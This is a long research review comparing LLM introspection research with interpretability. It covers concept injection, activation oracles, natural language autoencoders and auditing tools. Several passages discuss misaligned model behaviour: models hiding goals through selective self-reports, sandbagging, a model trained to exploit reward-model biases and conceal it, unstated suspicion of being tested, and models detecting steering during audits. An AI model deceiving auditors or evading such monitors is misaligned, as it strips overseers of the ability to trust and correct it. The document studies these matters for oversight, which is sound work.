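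The fourth experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The activations were more similar to the "aquariums" vector when the models were told to think about aquariums, though the similarity was usually above the baseline in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to do it. In Opus 4.1, the trace of the word faded by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. Lindsey notes that this control may not require introspection, but the experiment does show that researchers can find a concept in a model's activations that a reader would not find in its output.

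### What the test takes for granted

These experiments all assume that the vector labelled "dust" means dust to the model. Lindsey acknowledges that a vector may carry unintended meanings, and that it is hard to determine what any vector means to a model. The main evidence for the labels is that steering strongly enough with a vector makes the model mention the labelled word or related ideas. That suggests dust is part of what the vector means. But Lindsey took the activations just as the model was about to talk about dust, so the vector might also encode an intention to talk about it. The prefilling experiment may even depend on the vector encoding that intention.

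The "all caps" vector shows how the problem can affect the score. When Lindsey injected it, Opus 4.1 said the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. People often type in capitals when they want to shout, so we can't tell from this reply whether the vector encodes capital letters or shouting. If it encodes capital letters, the model was close but not quite right, but if it encodes shouting, the model described its own state correctly and the researcher's label was wrong.

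An error in interpretability therefore becomes an error in the introspection score. Suppose half of the 50 vectors didn't match their labels, and the model could never get a point for those. A success rate of 20% overall would then be 40% on the vectors that worked. The score could also be too high. If the vectors carried a general sense of strangeness along with the concept, the model might say yes because of the strangeness and then name the concept because the vector was pushing it to. Lindsey's random vectors partly control for this, since they show that a disturbance of the same size isn't enough.

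Researchers can't score the content of a self-report unless they know what the injected vector represents. Lindsey also subtracted concept vectors instead of adding them, and at strength 4 the model noticed these about as often as ordinary injections. It said that the thought was about "mirror", "home" or "Pennsylvania", among other things. Lindsey suspects that these answers were confabulations, but nobody knows what a subtracted "dust" vector represents, so the model could conceivably have been right. In this case interpretability would complement introspection research, because better methods for reading activations would let researchers check the model's answers.

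The experiment uses little interpretability, though. Making all 50 vectors takes 150 short prompts and some subtraction. Lindsey didn't need to reverse-engineer Claude or even train a sparse autoencoder. The experiment is a reason to fund better ways of establishing what a direction in a model means, but a much weaker reason to fund trying to understand the whole model.

### Checking a particular report

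Concept injection measures whether a model can notice a planted thought, but a good score doesn't show whether a particular report about an ordinary state is true, which is what an auditor usually wants to know. The closest work so far to a direct check is Atkinson and colleagues' study of imaginary shoppers, which compared the components a model used for choosing with those it used for reporting its preferences. Their method doesn't use the report's content, so in principle it would work even if nobody on the team could read the language the report was written in.

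Similarity scores aren't yet precise enough to judge a single model. They varied so much among accurate reporters that one scoring a standard deviation below that group's average would look like a typical inaccurate reporter. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat a high score as good evidence that a model reports accurately, and a low score as only weak evidence that it doesn't. Some accurate models with low scores may be what they call correct confabulators, which reach the right answer through a process unconnected to how they make their choices.

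They also concede that nobody can validate an internal measure without some setting in which the truth is already known, which limits the sceptics' argument. Atkinson and colleagues had such a setting because they had instilled the preferences themselves. Interpretability may let researchers extend a check from cases like this to cases where behaviour reveals nothing, but they need the easier cases first. Atkinson and colleagues don't know whether their measure would carry over to more complicated reports.

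### Lie detectors

Lindsey also considers what would happen if models became reliable at introspection. They could explain their decisions faithfully and point out gaps in their own reasoning. But a model that knows its own states might also recognise that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and learn to hide this by reporting selectively. Lindsey suggests that interpretability's most important job might then change from dissecting the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour to building "lie detectors" that validate what the model says about those mechanisms.

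On this forecast, interpretability would still be valuable, but its main use would shift from dissecting mechanisms to verifying reports. If a is spending on introspection research, b₁ is spending on dissection and b₂ is spending on verification, the forecast suggests that ∂²V/∂a∂b₂ is positive. The sign of ∂²V/∂a∂b₁ is less clear. Dissection could stop being the main use only because verification has become more important, while remaining just as valuable. It would lose value if people could get the same explanations by asking models. Whether introspection research complements or substitutes for interpretability as a whole therefore depends on how funders split their money between dissection and verification.

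Introspection research and interpretability are hard to separate completely. Lindsey points out that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. Researchers found this by tracing the calculations inside the model and comparing them with the model's explanation. To validate a model's reports about its mechanisms, researchers have to understand at least a sample of those mechanisms.

Checking becomes less valuable once reports are good enough. Suppose an auditor gains 1 by acting on a true report and loses 9 by acting on a false one, and a check always reveals whether a report is true. Let p be the share of reports that are true. With the check, the auditor acts only on true reports and gains p on average. Without it, the auditor can act on every report and get p − 9(1 − p) on average, or ignore them all and get nothing. The check is therefore worth the smaller of p and 9(1 − p).

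The value of checking rises as reports improve until 90% of them are true, then falls, to only 0.09 at 99%. Better introspection and better checking are therefore complements up to 90% and substitutes beyond it. The turning point is higher when a false report does more harm. Hao and colleagues asked three models about items missing from lists, and all three gave the real reason in well under 90% of replies, so they were still in the range where better reports would make checking more valuable.

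"Lie detector" is a slightly misleading name for the tool the sceptics need. A lie detector would look for signs that a model is saying something it represents as false. A model that confabulates may not represent its statement as false, because it has no more accurate account of itself. A tool that catches deliberate concealment could therefore miss every confabulation, and a funder would have to pay for checks on both.

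Better introspection could also make some checking tools less effective. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was in a test, they were relying on the model not to notice. Opus 4.1 sometimes notices reversed vectors, and according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. A model with that skill might realise that researchers were tampering with it and treat the tampering as a sign of a test. This problem applies to steering but not to probes, which don't change the activations. Probes have a different weakness, since the "aquariums" experiment suggests that models have some control over what their activations show.

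Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its focus from reverse-engineering towards monitoring and finding the causes of bad behaviour, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be revealing less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigations of misconduct also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which the team tries to find out from its activations. This is close to the role Lindsey foresaw in 2025, but it is urgent now because models' own words are becoming a poorer guide.

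## The view that the two are becoming one method

If what models say is becoming a poorer guide to their states, and their activations are hard to read, a tool that turns activations into words is an obvious remedy. Trained explainers are meant to do this, and on the third view they mean that researchers don't have to choose between introspection research and interpretability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such models could become the main way researchers study activations. These models might even predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

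How much other interpretability research a trained explainer needs depends on what it learns from. If it needs a lot, progress on explainers makes that research more valuable.

### Learning from interpretability experiments

The explainers that Li and colleagues trained depend on older methods the most. Li and colleagues treat an interpretability procedure as a function T. Given a target model M and a question q about it, the procedure returns an explanation, T(M, q). They train the explainer to give the same explanation without running the procedure, by minimising

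L = −E_q[log p(T(M, q) | q)]

Here p is the probability that the explainer assigns to the procedure's answer, and E_q is the average over questions. An explainer that gives this answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on the question, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether the procedure's answer is correct, so the explainer also learns the procedure's mistakes.

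To find out automatically what kind of text activates a given direction in the model, a procedure tries out descriptions such as "city names". For each one, another language model, called a simulator, predicts how strongly every word in some sample texts should activate the direction. The procedure keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations. Li and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and their descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue. They fed each direction to the explainer in place of the numbers that normally represent a word.

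Another question concerns activation patching. A model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Researchers run it again with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". If the answer changes to "Italy", the replaced activations carried information about the city. The explainer has to predict whether the answer will change, and to what. The remaining question asks for the same prediction when researchers delete a hint from the text instead of replacing activations.

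After training, Llama 3.1 8B described its own directions better than Qwen3-8B described them. A judge model compared both sets of descriptions with the catalogue's and gave Llama 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen 70.3. The gap was wider on complete activations, which neither model had trained on. Based on the simulator's predictions, Llama's descriptions of these scored 49.7 and Qwen's scored 21.1. When Qwen was the target, Qwen was exactly right about patching 64.0% of the time and about hints 83.4% of the time, compared with 54.1% and 58.1% for Llama. Without training, Qwen was exactly right 5.0% and 8.9% of the time.

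With 0.8% of the data, or 1,024 labelled directions per layer, Llama matched the look-up method, which repeats the description of the most similar labelled direction. It also reached between 71% and 89% of its own final scores, depending on the measure. This suggests that the sign of the cross-effect depends on how many labels already exist. An explainer makes the first thousand labels per layer more useful, because it can extend them to directions nobody has labelled, but it makes later labels less useful, because it could have described most of those directions anyway.

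Li and colleagues take their results as evidence of privileged access, but Llama 3 8B, the target's predecessor, described Llama 3.1 8B just as well, with scores of 77.0 and 49.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9 with the judge, or 74.1 when it started from a ready-made conversion between the two models' activations. The results seem to depend on how similar the models' activations are, which is the same problem that Song and colleagues raised about self-prediction. This helps auditors, because they can use a closely related model in place of the target.

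The results also concern self-explanation only in a loose sense, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The target model stays fixed while a copy learns to explain it, so the copy describes the model it used to be. This avoids the danger that learning to explain itself changes how a model behaves, which Li describes in *Introspective Interpretability*. But the model that talks to the doctor about acid reflux is not the one that gives the explanation.

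Li and colleagues call their method a "scalable complement" to existing techniques, though in practice it is a substitute. When the stakes are high, it is a complement in the stricter sense, because they want more rigorous techniques to validate the explainer's output.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers that need activations but no results from older procedures. The auditor runs a suspect model on a prompt and records its activations at one layer. The oracle, a retrained copy of the original model, receives the layer's number, a row of placeholders and a question in ordinary language. At each placeholder, a recorded activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h in an early layer:

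h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Scaling v to the same length as h lets a single oracle read activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations. Lindsey injected concepts into Claude in much the same way, but the oracle, unlike Claude, was trained to describe what researchers inject.

The oracle's training set has about a million examples. In roughly 600,000 of them, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The rest ask yes-or-no questions about a text, or questions about instructions the model was following, such as to talk like a pirate. Researchers know the answers because they have the text. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

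Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models, although the oracles had never trained on activations from one. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden, encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. The oracles also beat the best prompting method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. When a model had trained on bad advice, the oracle helped an auditing agent identify the topic, such as risky finance, but usually not that anything was wrong with the model. An existing method did equally well after being tuned separately for each task.

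*Would this change your answer?* showed that tools like these add nothing to a transcript for predicting the effect of an edit. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a 2026 study supervised by Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, examined why oracles give disappointing results on safety tasks. Almost half of the answers were vague or generic, and two other problems can make even a good answer misleading.

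The oracle may recover nearby text and paraphrase it, which is what most of its training rewards. To test this, the researchers gave a model maths problems, some complete and some with a crucial fact missing. They collected 54 phrases that the model wrote for both kinds of problem, such as "That means we only need to". The words were the same, but the model's state should have differed. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never identified the missing information.

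The oracle may also answer from information in its own weights. Qwen3 contains information about the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square but avoids discussing them, and an oracle made from Qwen3 contains that information too. When the researchers asked what the model was hiding, the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them, apparently because its training had loosened the censorship. An auditor who saw only the answer would have assumed that it came from the model's activations.

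The oracle did little better than chance at detecting sycophancy, the fault in the acid reflux case. Given the model's whole reply, it scored 0.60 at telling swayed answers from unswayed ones, where 0.5 is guessing, but the test used only 20 prompts. A probe scored 0.77, although the researchers tested it on the same examples they had trained it on.

Still, oracles do get some information from activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words, using inputs that were identical except for the activations. An oracle that ignored the activations could be right at most one time in 20, and all four did better. In the Nanda and Rajamanoharan project, an oracle also detected that researchers were steering a model towards pirates before the text showed any sign of it. But an auditor can't tell from a single answer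 whether it came from the activations, the text or the oracle's memory.

An oracle can also be too similar to the model it reads. Oracles normally start from a version of the model without the suspected fault. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that oracles built from a model that already had an odd habit rarely identified the habit. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* similarly found that oracles built from a model that was keeping a word secret seldom recovered the word. An oracle that resembles the model can read its activations more easily, but it may also have the same fault. If the fault arose during the model's first training on text, there may be no clean version to start from.

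### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles still need training questions with known answers, and researchers rarely know the answers to the questions that matter most, such as what a model is trying to do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got round this with a natural language autoencoder, which has two parts, both made from the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. They train together to minimise the average squared error:

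L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of the activation h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect one.

Without training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never seen an activation in place of a word. The team therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a model reading them would be thinking about. They trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses, a stage called the warm start, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor could turn back into the right activation, and penalised it for straying too far from how it wrote after the warm start. The final scores were 0.6 to 0.8.

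Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating one user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, and before any plausible clue in the message. The team guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and found such examples when they searched the training data. An auditor with an oracle would have had to think of asking about Russian, and the question might have led the oracle to the answer.

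In another case, the model had to use a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The team confirmed this with attribution graphs, an older technique that estimates how sparse autoencoder features contribute to an output.

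The audit also looked for unstated suspicions of being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions suggested such suspicion 16% of the time, though it never appeared in the model's output. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in ordinary conversations.

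Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on simply asking Opus 4.6 whether it was in a test. A model that hadn't suspected anything could work it out from the whole conversation once asked, and a deceptive model could lie. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less to reason from. To check its readings, the team made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from thinking it was in a test. The readings generally changed as expected. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply that the readings would have changed in the same way if the activations had represented only that a prompt looked artificial, without any belief about being tested.

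Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing benchmark on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, share 52 biases. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly liked that. An AI agent had to find the motive behind these habits. By Anthropic's figures, agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, and agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

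Even a 13% success rate could be useful if an auditor can repeat the investigation. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 75% chance of finding the motive at least once, compared with 26% for a method that works 3% of the time. But the auditor would then have up to ten different hypotheses and need a way to pick out the right one, so a better source of hypotheses makes a reliable way to test them more valuable.

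### What reconstruction leaves unchecked

The training objective doesn't measure whether a description is true. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" whenever an activation encoded a rabbit, and the reconstructor learned the same code, the reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was wrong. Šekrst and Geld make essentially this objection when they argue that a sentence can pick out an activation without explaining what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. That is evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but it doesn't rule out a code like the "teapot" one, which would survive translation.

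*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested something close to this with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers asked Claude for false statements about each text and used them for the warm start. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. One likely reason is that its descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends heavily on that word. The normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims was also low, falling from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% by the end of training.

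Anthropic's larger autoencoders do better. By the same account, 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about a text's theme were right, as were 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that descriptions from open models became more useful and less well supported at the same time. Chen's remedy is to score a description by the whole range of activations it fits, instead of a single best guess. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in confabulation.

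All these figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has comparable figures for claims about what a model is thinking. Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur over several words and confirming them by other means.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether natural language autoencoders reveal anything that asking the model does not. They had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. With almost all of the 32 ways of asking they tried, Qwen did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. So its activations held information that it could not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text than Qwen did, so an autoencoder has less to add when a stronger model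 can read the same text, but an auditor of a frontier model has no stronger model to use.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an autoencoder a worse auditing tool. All their test scores rose over the first 100 rounds. After that, descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or the method behind a maths answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. Detecting whether a hint had caused a wrong answer hardly improved after the first 100 rounds, whatever they changed. They suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. If so, the auditor would learn more from a rerun in the acid reflux case.

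Training without labels reduces the dependence on older tools. Li and colleagues could ask only questions that an existing procedure could already answer, whereas an autoencoder trained without labels needs only activations and the warm start. Better sparse autoencoder labels would therefore add little to its training. But this training takes a lot of computing. Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbalizer also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so an auditor can't run it over all of a long transcript.

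Older tools still helped Anthropic decide which layer to read. In the auditing benchmark, the team chose one just before the model's midpoint because earlier interpretability work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the reward models behind them. Without the earlier finding, the team might have chosen the wrong layer and missed the model's motive.

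### Transluce's plan for an oversight model

Transluce, a research organisation, wants to train an explainer, or oversight model, on experiments of every kind. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes writing each experiment as a short program, running it on the target model and recording the results. The oversight model learns to predict some of these results from the others. One program tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. It gives the target the same kind of task with and without a label saying it is a safety evaluation, and a judge model scores the replies. The oversight model must then work out which kinds of task would produce a large gap between the two scores.

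Transluce hopes to draw about 100,000 programs from published papers and run each on about 10,000 inputs, for a billion examples. Many of the programs would come from interpretability research, including steering, probing and patching. The oversight model would take activations as input along with text, and people could check its answers by running the code.

Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be wrong, because it records what the program returned. That is true, but the program may not measure what its name suggests. A target might ignore the label, or the judge might mistake a short answer for a poor one, and the oversight model would then learn to predict the wrong thing. So far this is a plan, and its first stage is to show that the training works on a few separate tasks. If it succeeds, well-designed interpretability experiments would gain a second use as training data,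 which would be one of the field's clearest cases of complements, although well-designed behavioural experiments would gain just as much.

### From outside reader to self-report

These methods range roughly from a separate model studying the target to the target reporting on itself.

| Method | What gives the description | What it receives | Where its training answers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
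| Transluce's planned oversight model | A separate model | Code, text and activations | Experiments on the target |
| Activation oracle | A retrained copy, usually of an earlier version | Activations and a question | Text that researchers already have |
| Natural language autoencoder | A retrained copy of the target or a close relative | One activation | Claude's guesses, then reconstruction |
| Explainers of Li and colleagues | A retrained copy or another model | A direction, an activation or the text alone | Interpretability procedures and reruns |
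| Ordinary self-report | The target itself | A question | Usually no special training |

The hint question in Li and colleagues' work comes closest to self-report, since a copy of the target reads the same text the target read and receives no activations. Even in this case, the target's own states don't cause the answer, so none of the trained explainers meets the definition of introspection.

Better explainers make some older tools less useful. In Anthropic's auditing benchmark, sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents, with or without training data, while the natural language autoencoder did. A funder who expects explainers to keep improving has less reason to pay for ever larger dictionaries of labelled features. Methods that test a claim by intervening, such as steering and patching, become more valuable because explainers produce many more claims to test.

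An auditor who can read a model's suspicions from its activations has less need for the model to answer honestly, so for auditors interpretability and introspection are substitutes. For researchers, though, a reliable explainer would provide ground truth about states that never show up in behaviour, which introspection research badly lacks. They could train a model to report its suspicions and score the reports against the explainer's readings. This would work only if the explainer were more reliable than the reports. If the explainer is a copy of the same model, its readings and the reports may agree because they share a mistake.

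Progress in introspection may also improve explainers, since most of them start as copies of the model they explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their warm start works partly because models can already describe their own activations to some extent. If so, a more introspective model might be a better starting point, but there is little evidence for this yet. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests, even though it reconstructed activations less accurately than the autoencoders for two smaller Claude models. However, the three autoencoders had different amounts of training.

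Merging the methods therefore doesn't settle how to divide the money. It replaces the choice between asking a model about itself and looking inside it with a choice between building explainers and checking them. In the earlier example, better reports made checking less valuable once accuracy passed 90%. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is still well short of that, even on the theme of a text.

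## Do reports track internal states or only register that something is odd?

If the model that diagnosed acid reflux could report only that something was unusual, the auditor would still have to look inside it to find out what. Most of the evidence on whether models can report more than this comes from studies that repeat, criticise or analyse in detail Lindsey's concept injection experiment.

### A bias towards "yes"

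Lindsey found that injection didn't simply make Claude say yes to everything, but Hahami, Sinha and colleagues found that it did have this effect on Llama 3.1 8B (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2026, first released in December 2025). They injected a concept into a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model seemed to be right 97.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

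They then repeated Lindsey's control, making the same injections but asking factual questions whose correct answer is "no". They measured how far the injection moved the model's score for "yes" relative to "no". The shift was 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, so the model's apparent success was entirely due to a bias toward "yes".

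Detecting an injection may therefore take a larger model. But even the small model did well on tasks where a bias towards "yes" doesn't help. When Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. When they injected it into one sentence out of ten, the model found the right one up to 88% of the time. Both results depended on injecting in the first few layers, and accuracy fell to chance for later layers.

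The model can therefore use information about where its activations changed and by how much, but it may not treat the change as internal. An injection at layer 2 changes activations that are still close to the words themselves, so later layers may process the sentence much as if it contained an odd word. Hahami and colleagues found that every attention head in the next layer shifted its attention towards the injected sentence, and that the model then took many more layers to turn this into an answer. They conclude that the model relies on the general-purpose machinery it uses for text, not on a special circuit for introspection.

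### Noticing without knowing what

A steered model may name the injected concept without having recognised it. Morris and Plunkett call this problem causal bypassing. As *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) explains, the intervention causes an accurate-looking report without acting through the state being reported.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, could detect and name concepts injected into them. The study used 821 concepts and counted only coherent replies. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so their true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of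 the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept. A model with partial access to the concept should instead make near misses, such as "ocean" for "aquariums".

Lederman and Mahowald also changed naming without changing detection much. In one experiment, replacing the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. This fits a model that detects something unusual, starts with a default guess and sometimes drifts towards the injected concept as steering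 continues.

Another experiment only partly supports this account. When the researchers stopped steering before the reply, Qwen detected injections about as often as when steering continued, but it mentioned the right concept far less often if the injection was at layer 50 or later. For injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping made no significant difference to how often it mentioned the concept, so some information about the concept had remained in the model's activations, though the model may not have recognised it.

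Even the detection rates partly reflect a bias toward answering yes. Qwen showed little of this bias on factual questions, but more on absurd questions that resembled the original prompt. With a strong injection at layer 30, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald interpreted that last control differently in an earlier version of the paper, and now call that analysis incomplete. They still find a real effect at some layers, where Qwen said yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any of the controls.

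### Removing the vector before asking

If steering during the reply explains correct naming, removing the vector before the reply should prevent it. *Latent Introspection*, a February 2026 study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, tested this on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked the model about the injection. The vector could then affect the answer only through the stored results of processing that exchange, which the model uses when processing later text.

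At first the injection had almost no effect, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added to the prompt the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states. With these additions, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

The model also registered much that its answers didn't show. The researchers used a logit lens, which applies the model's final word-choosing step to an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. The signal for "yes" peaked around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in their larger models. When those models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. An auditor who asks the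 question and reads the answer from a middle layer could therefore learn something that they couldn't learn from the reply alone or from activations recorded without the question.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine, again reading the answer before the last layers. With the best prompt, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was the right answer and "death" 89% of the time when it was, but it never picked "cats" or "bread" when they were. Overall, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17, whereas a general sense that something was odd would carry none.

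This is the best evidence against the view that models register only that something is odd, but it may not be evidence of self-knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the effects of steering can persist without the model recognising them. If its activations are still shifted towards "death", the model may pick that word from the list for that reason alone. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that the model monitors itself. Their results give some grounds for caution, since the model picked concepts best under a prompt where it detected injections no better than chance.

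The model also showed little ability to identify what had been done to it. When the researchers told it, falsely, that they might have fine-tuned its weights, it detected the change about as well as when they told it the truth. Results varied greatly between models. The document that helped Qwen reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%. A "no" to an auditor's question may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's internal state.

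### Tampering with the text

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested more directly whether models can tell a change in their activations from a change in their input. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), they added trials that left the activations alone and changed the prompt instead, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and related everything to it.

In the first version of the test, the model could report an injected thought or no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B rarely gave false alarms on untouched trials and detected a fair share of the injections, much as Claude had. But they also reported tampered prompts as injections. That could have been because they had no better option, so the researchers added one for tampered prompts. Llama then did little better than guessing and mostly chose injection, while Gemma mostly chose no intervention.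 Qwen2.5-72B hardly ever reported either injections or tampered prompts. None of the three models could reliably tell an injection from a tampered prompt.

Singh and colleagues conclude that Lindsey's result may reflect a general ability to detect irregularities. The Qwen result adds little to their case, because that model had not detected injections in the simpler test either. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got 79% to 94% accuracy from the same model with a different set-up and a document in the prompt. The models that did detect injections are more of a problem for Lindsey's interpretation, because their "yes" answers didn't distinguish an altered activation from a strange instruction.

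A model can correctly report a state it is in while being wrong about where that state came from. For example, a prompt about being obsessed with bread presumably makes the model's activations represent bread more strongly. If the model then reports an injected thought about bread, it has the content right but the origin wrong. An auditor can correct the mistake about origin by reading the prompt, but would find it much harder to work out the content if the model reported only that something was odd.

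### Predicting labels from a model's own activations

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments modelled on biofeedback, in which people learn to regulate their heart rate or brain activity by watching a readout of it. Ji-An and colleagues had measured Llama's activations along a chosen direction as it read short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. They used the measurements to give each description one of two labels, then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. Since the labels came from the model's own activations, they took its success as evidence that it could monitor those activations.

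A label can come from activations and still be predictable from the text. For a test of privileged access, the text must carry little information about the label, and the activations must carry a lot. In this experiment, one version of the label largely tracked whether the behaviour was wrong, which anyone can judge by reading the description.

Singh and colleagues removed that clue by shuffling the right-and-wrong labels before training the probe that defined the direction. The new direction still gave a definite measurement for every sentence, but the measurement was unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common label. In another version, the direction came from the main pattern of variation in the activations, and a simple classifier that saw only the model's initial representation of the words did as well as the model.

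They found the same in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked models to predict how strongly their activations favoured a learned fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false alternative in the prompt, such as Rome. Gemma 3 27B predicted the strength of the learned fact correctly 48% of the time. A classifier given only the words corresponding to "France" and "Rome" in each example, with no indication that the prompt contained a conflict, was right 57% of the time.

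These results show that the original tests couldn't distinguish introspection from reading, but not that the models lacked access to their activations. The shuffled test is also very demanding, since the model has to learn a meaningless direction from a few examples. A model might fail it and still be able to report states that matter to its behaviour. For an auditor, though, the classifier is a serious alternative to the model's reports, because it gets the same answers without relying on the model's honesty.

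### The components behind a report

Two studies examined models' internals to find out how an injection leads to a report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), Macar and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B using transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they use a large dictionary of features to approximate what one component of a layer does. Many of these features respond to a recognisable kind of text.

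They found a group of features in the later layers, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "no". An injection activates many weaker features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. Some carriers relate to the concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to things like interjections in informal text.

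Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features' activity. When they reset the leading gates to their usual level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates the levels from an injection in a run without one, the model reported a thought that wasn't there up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity, but no small group of carriers had much effect on detection.

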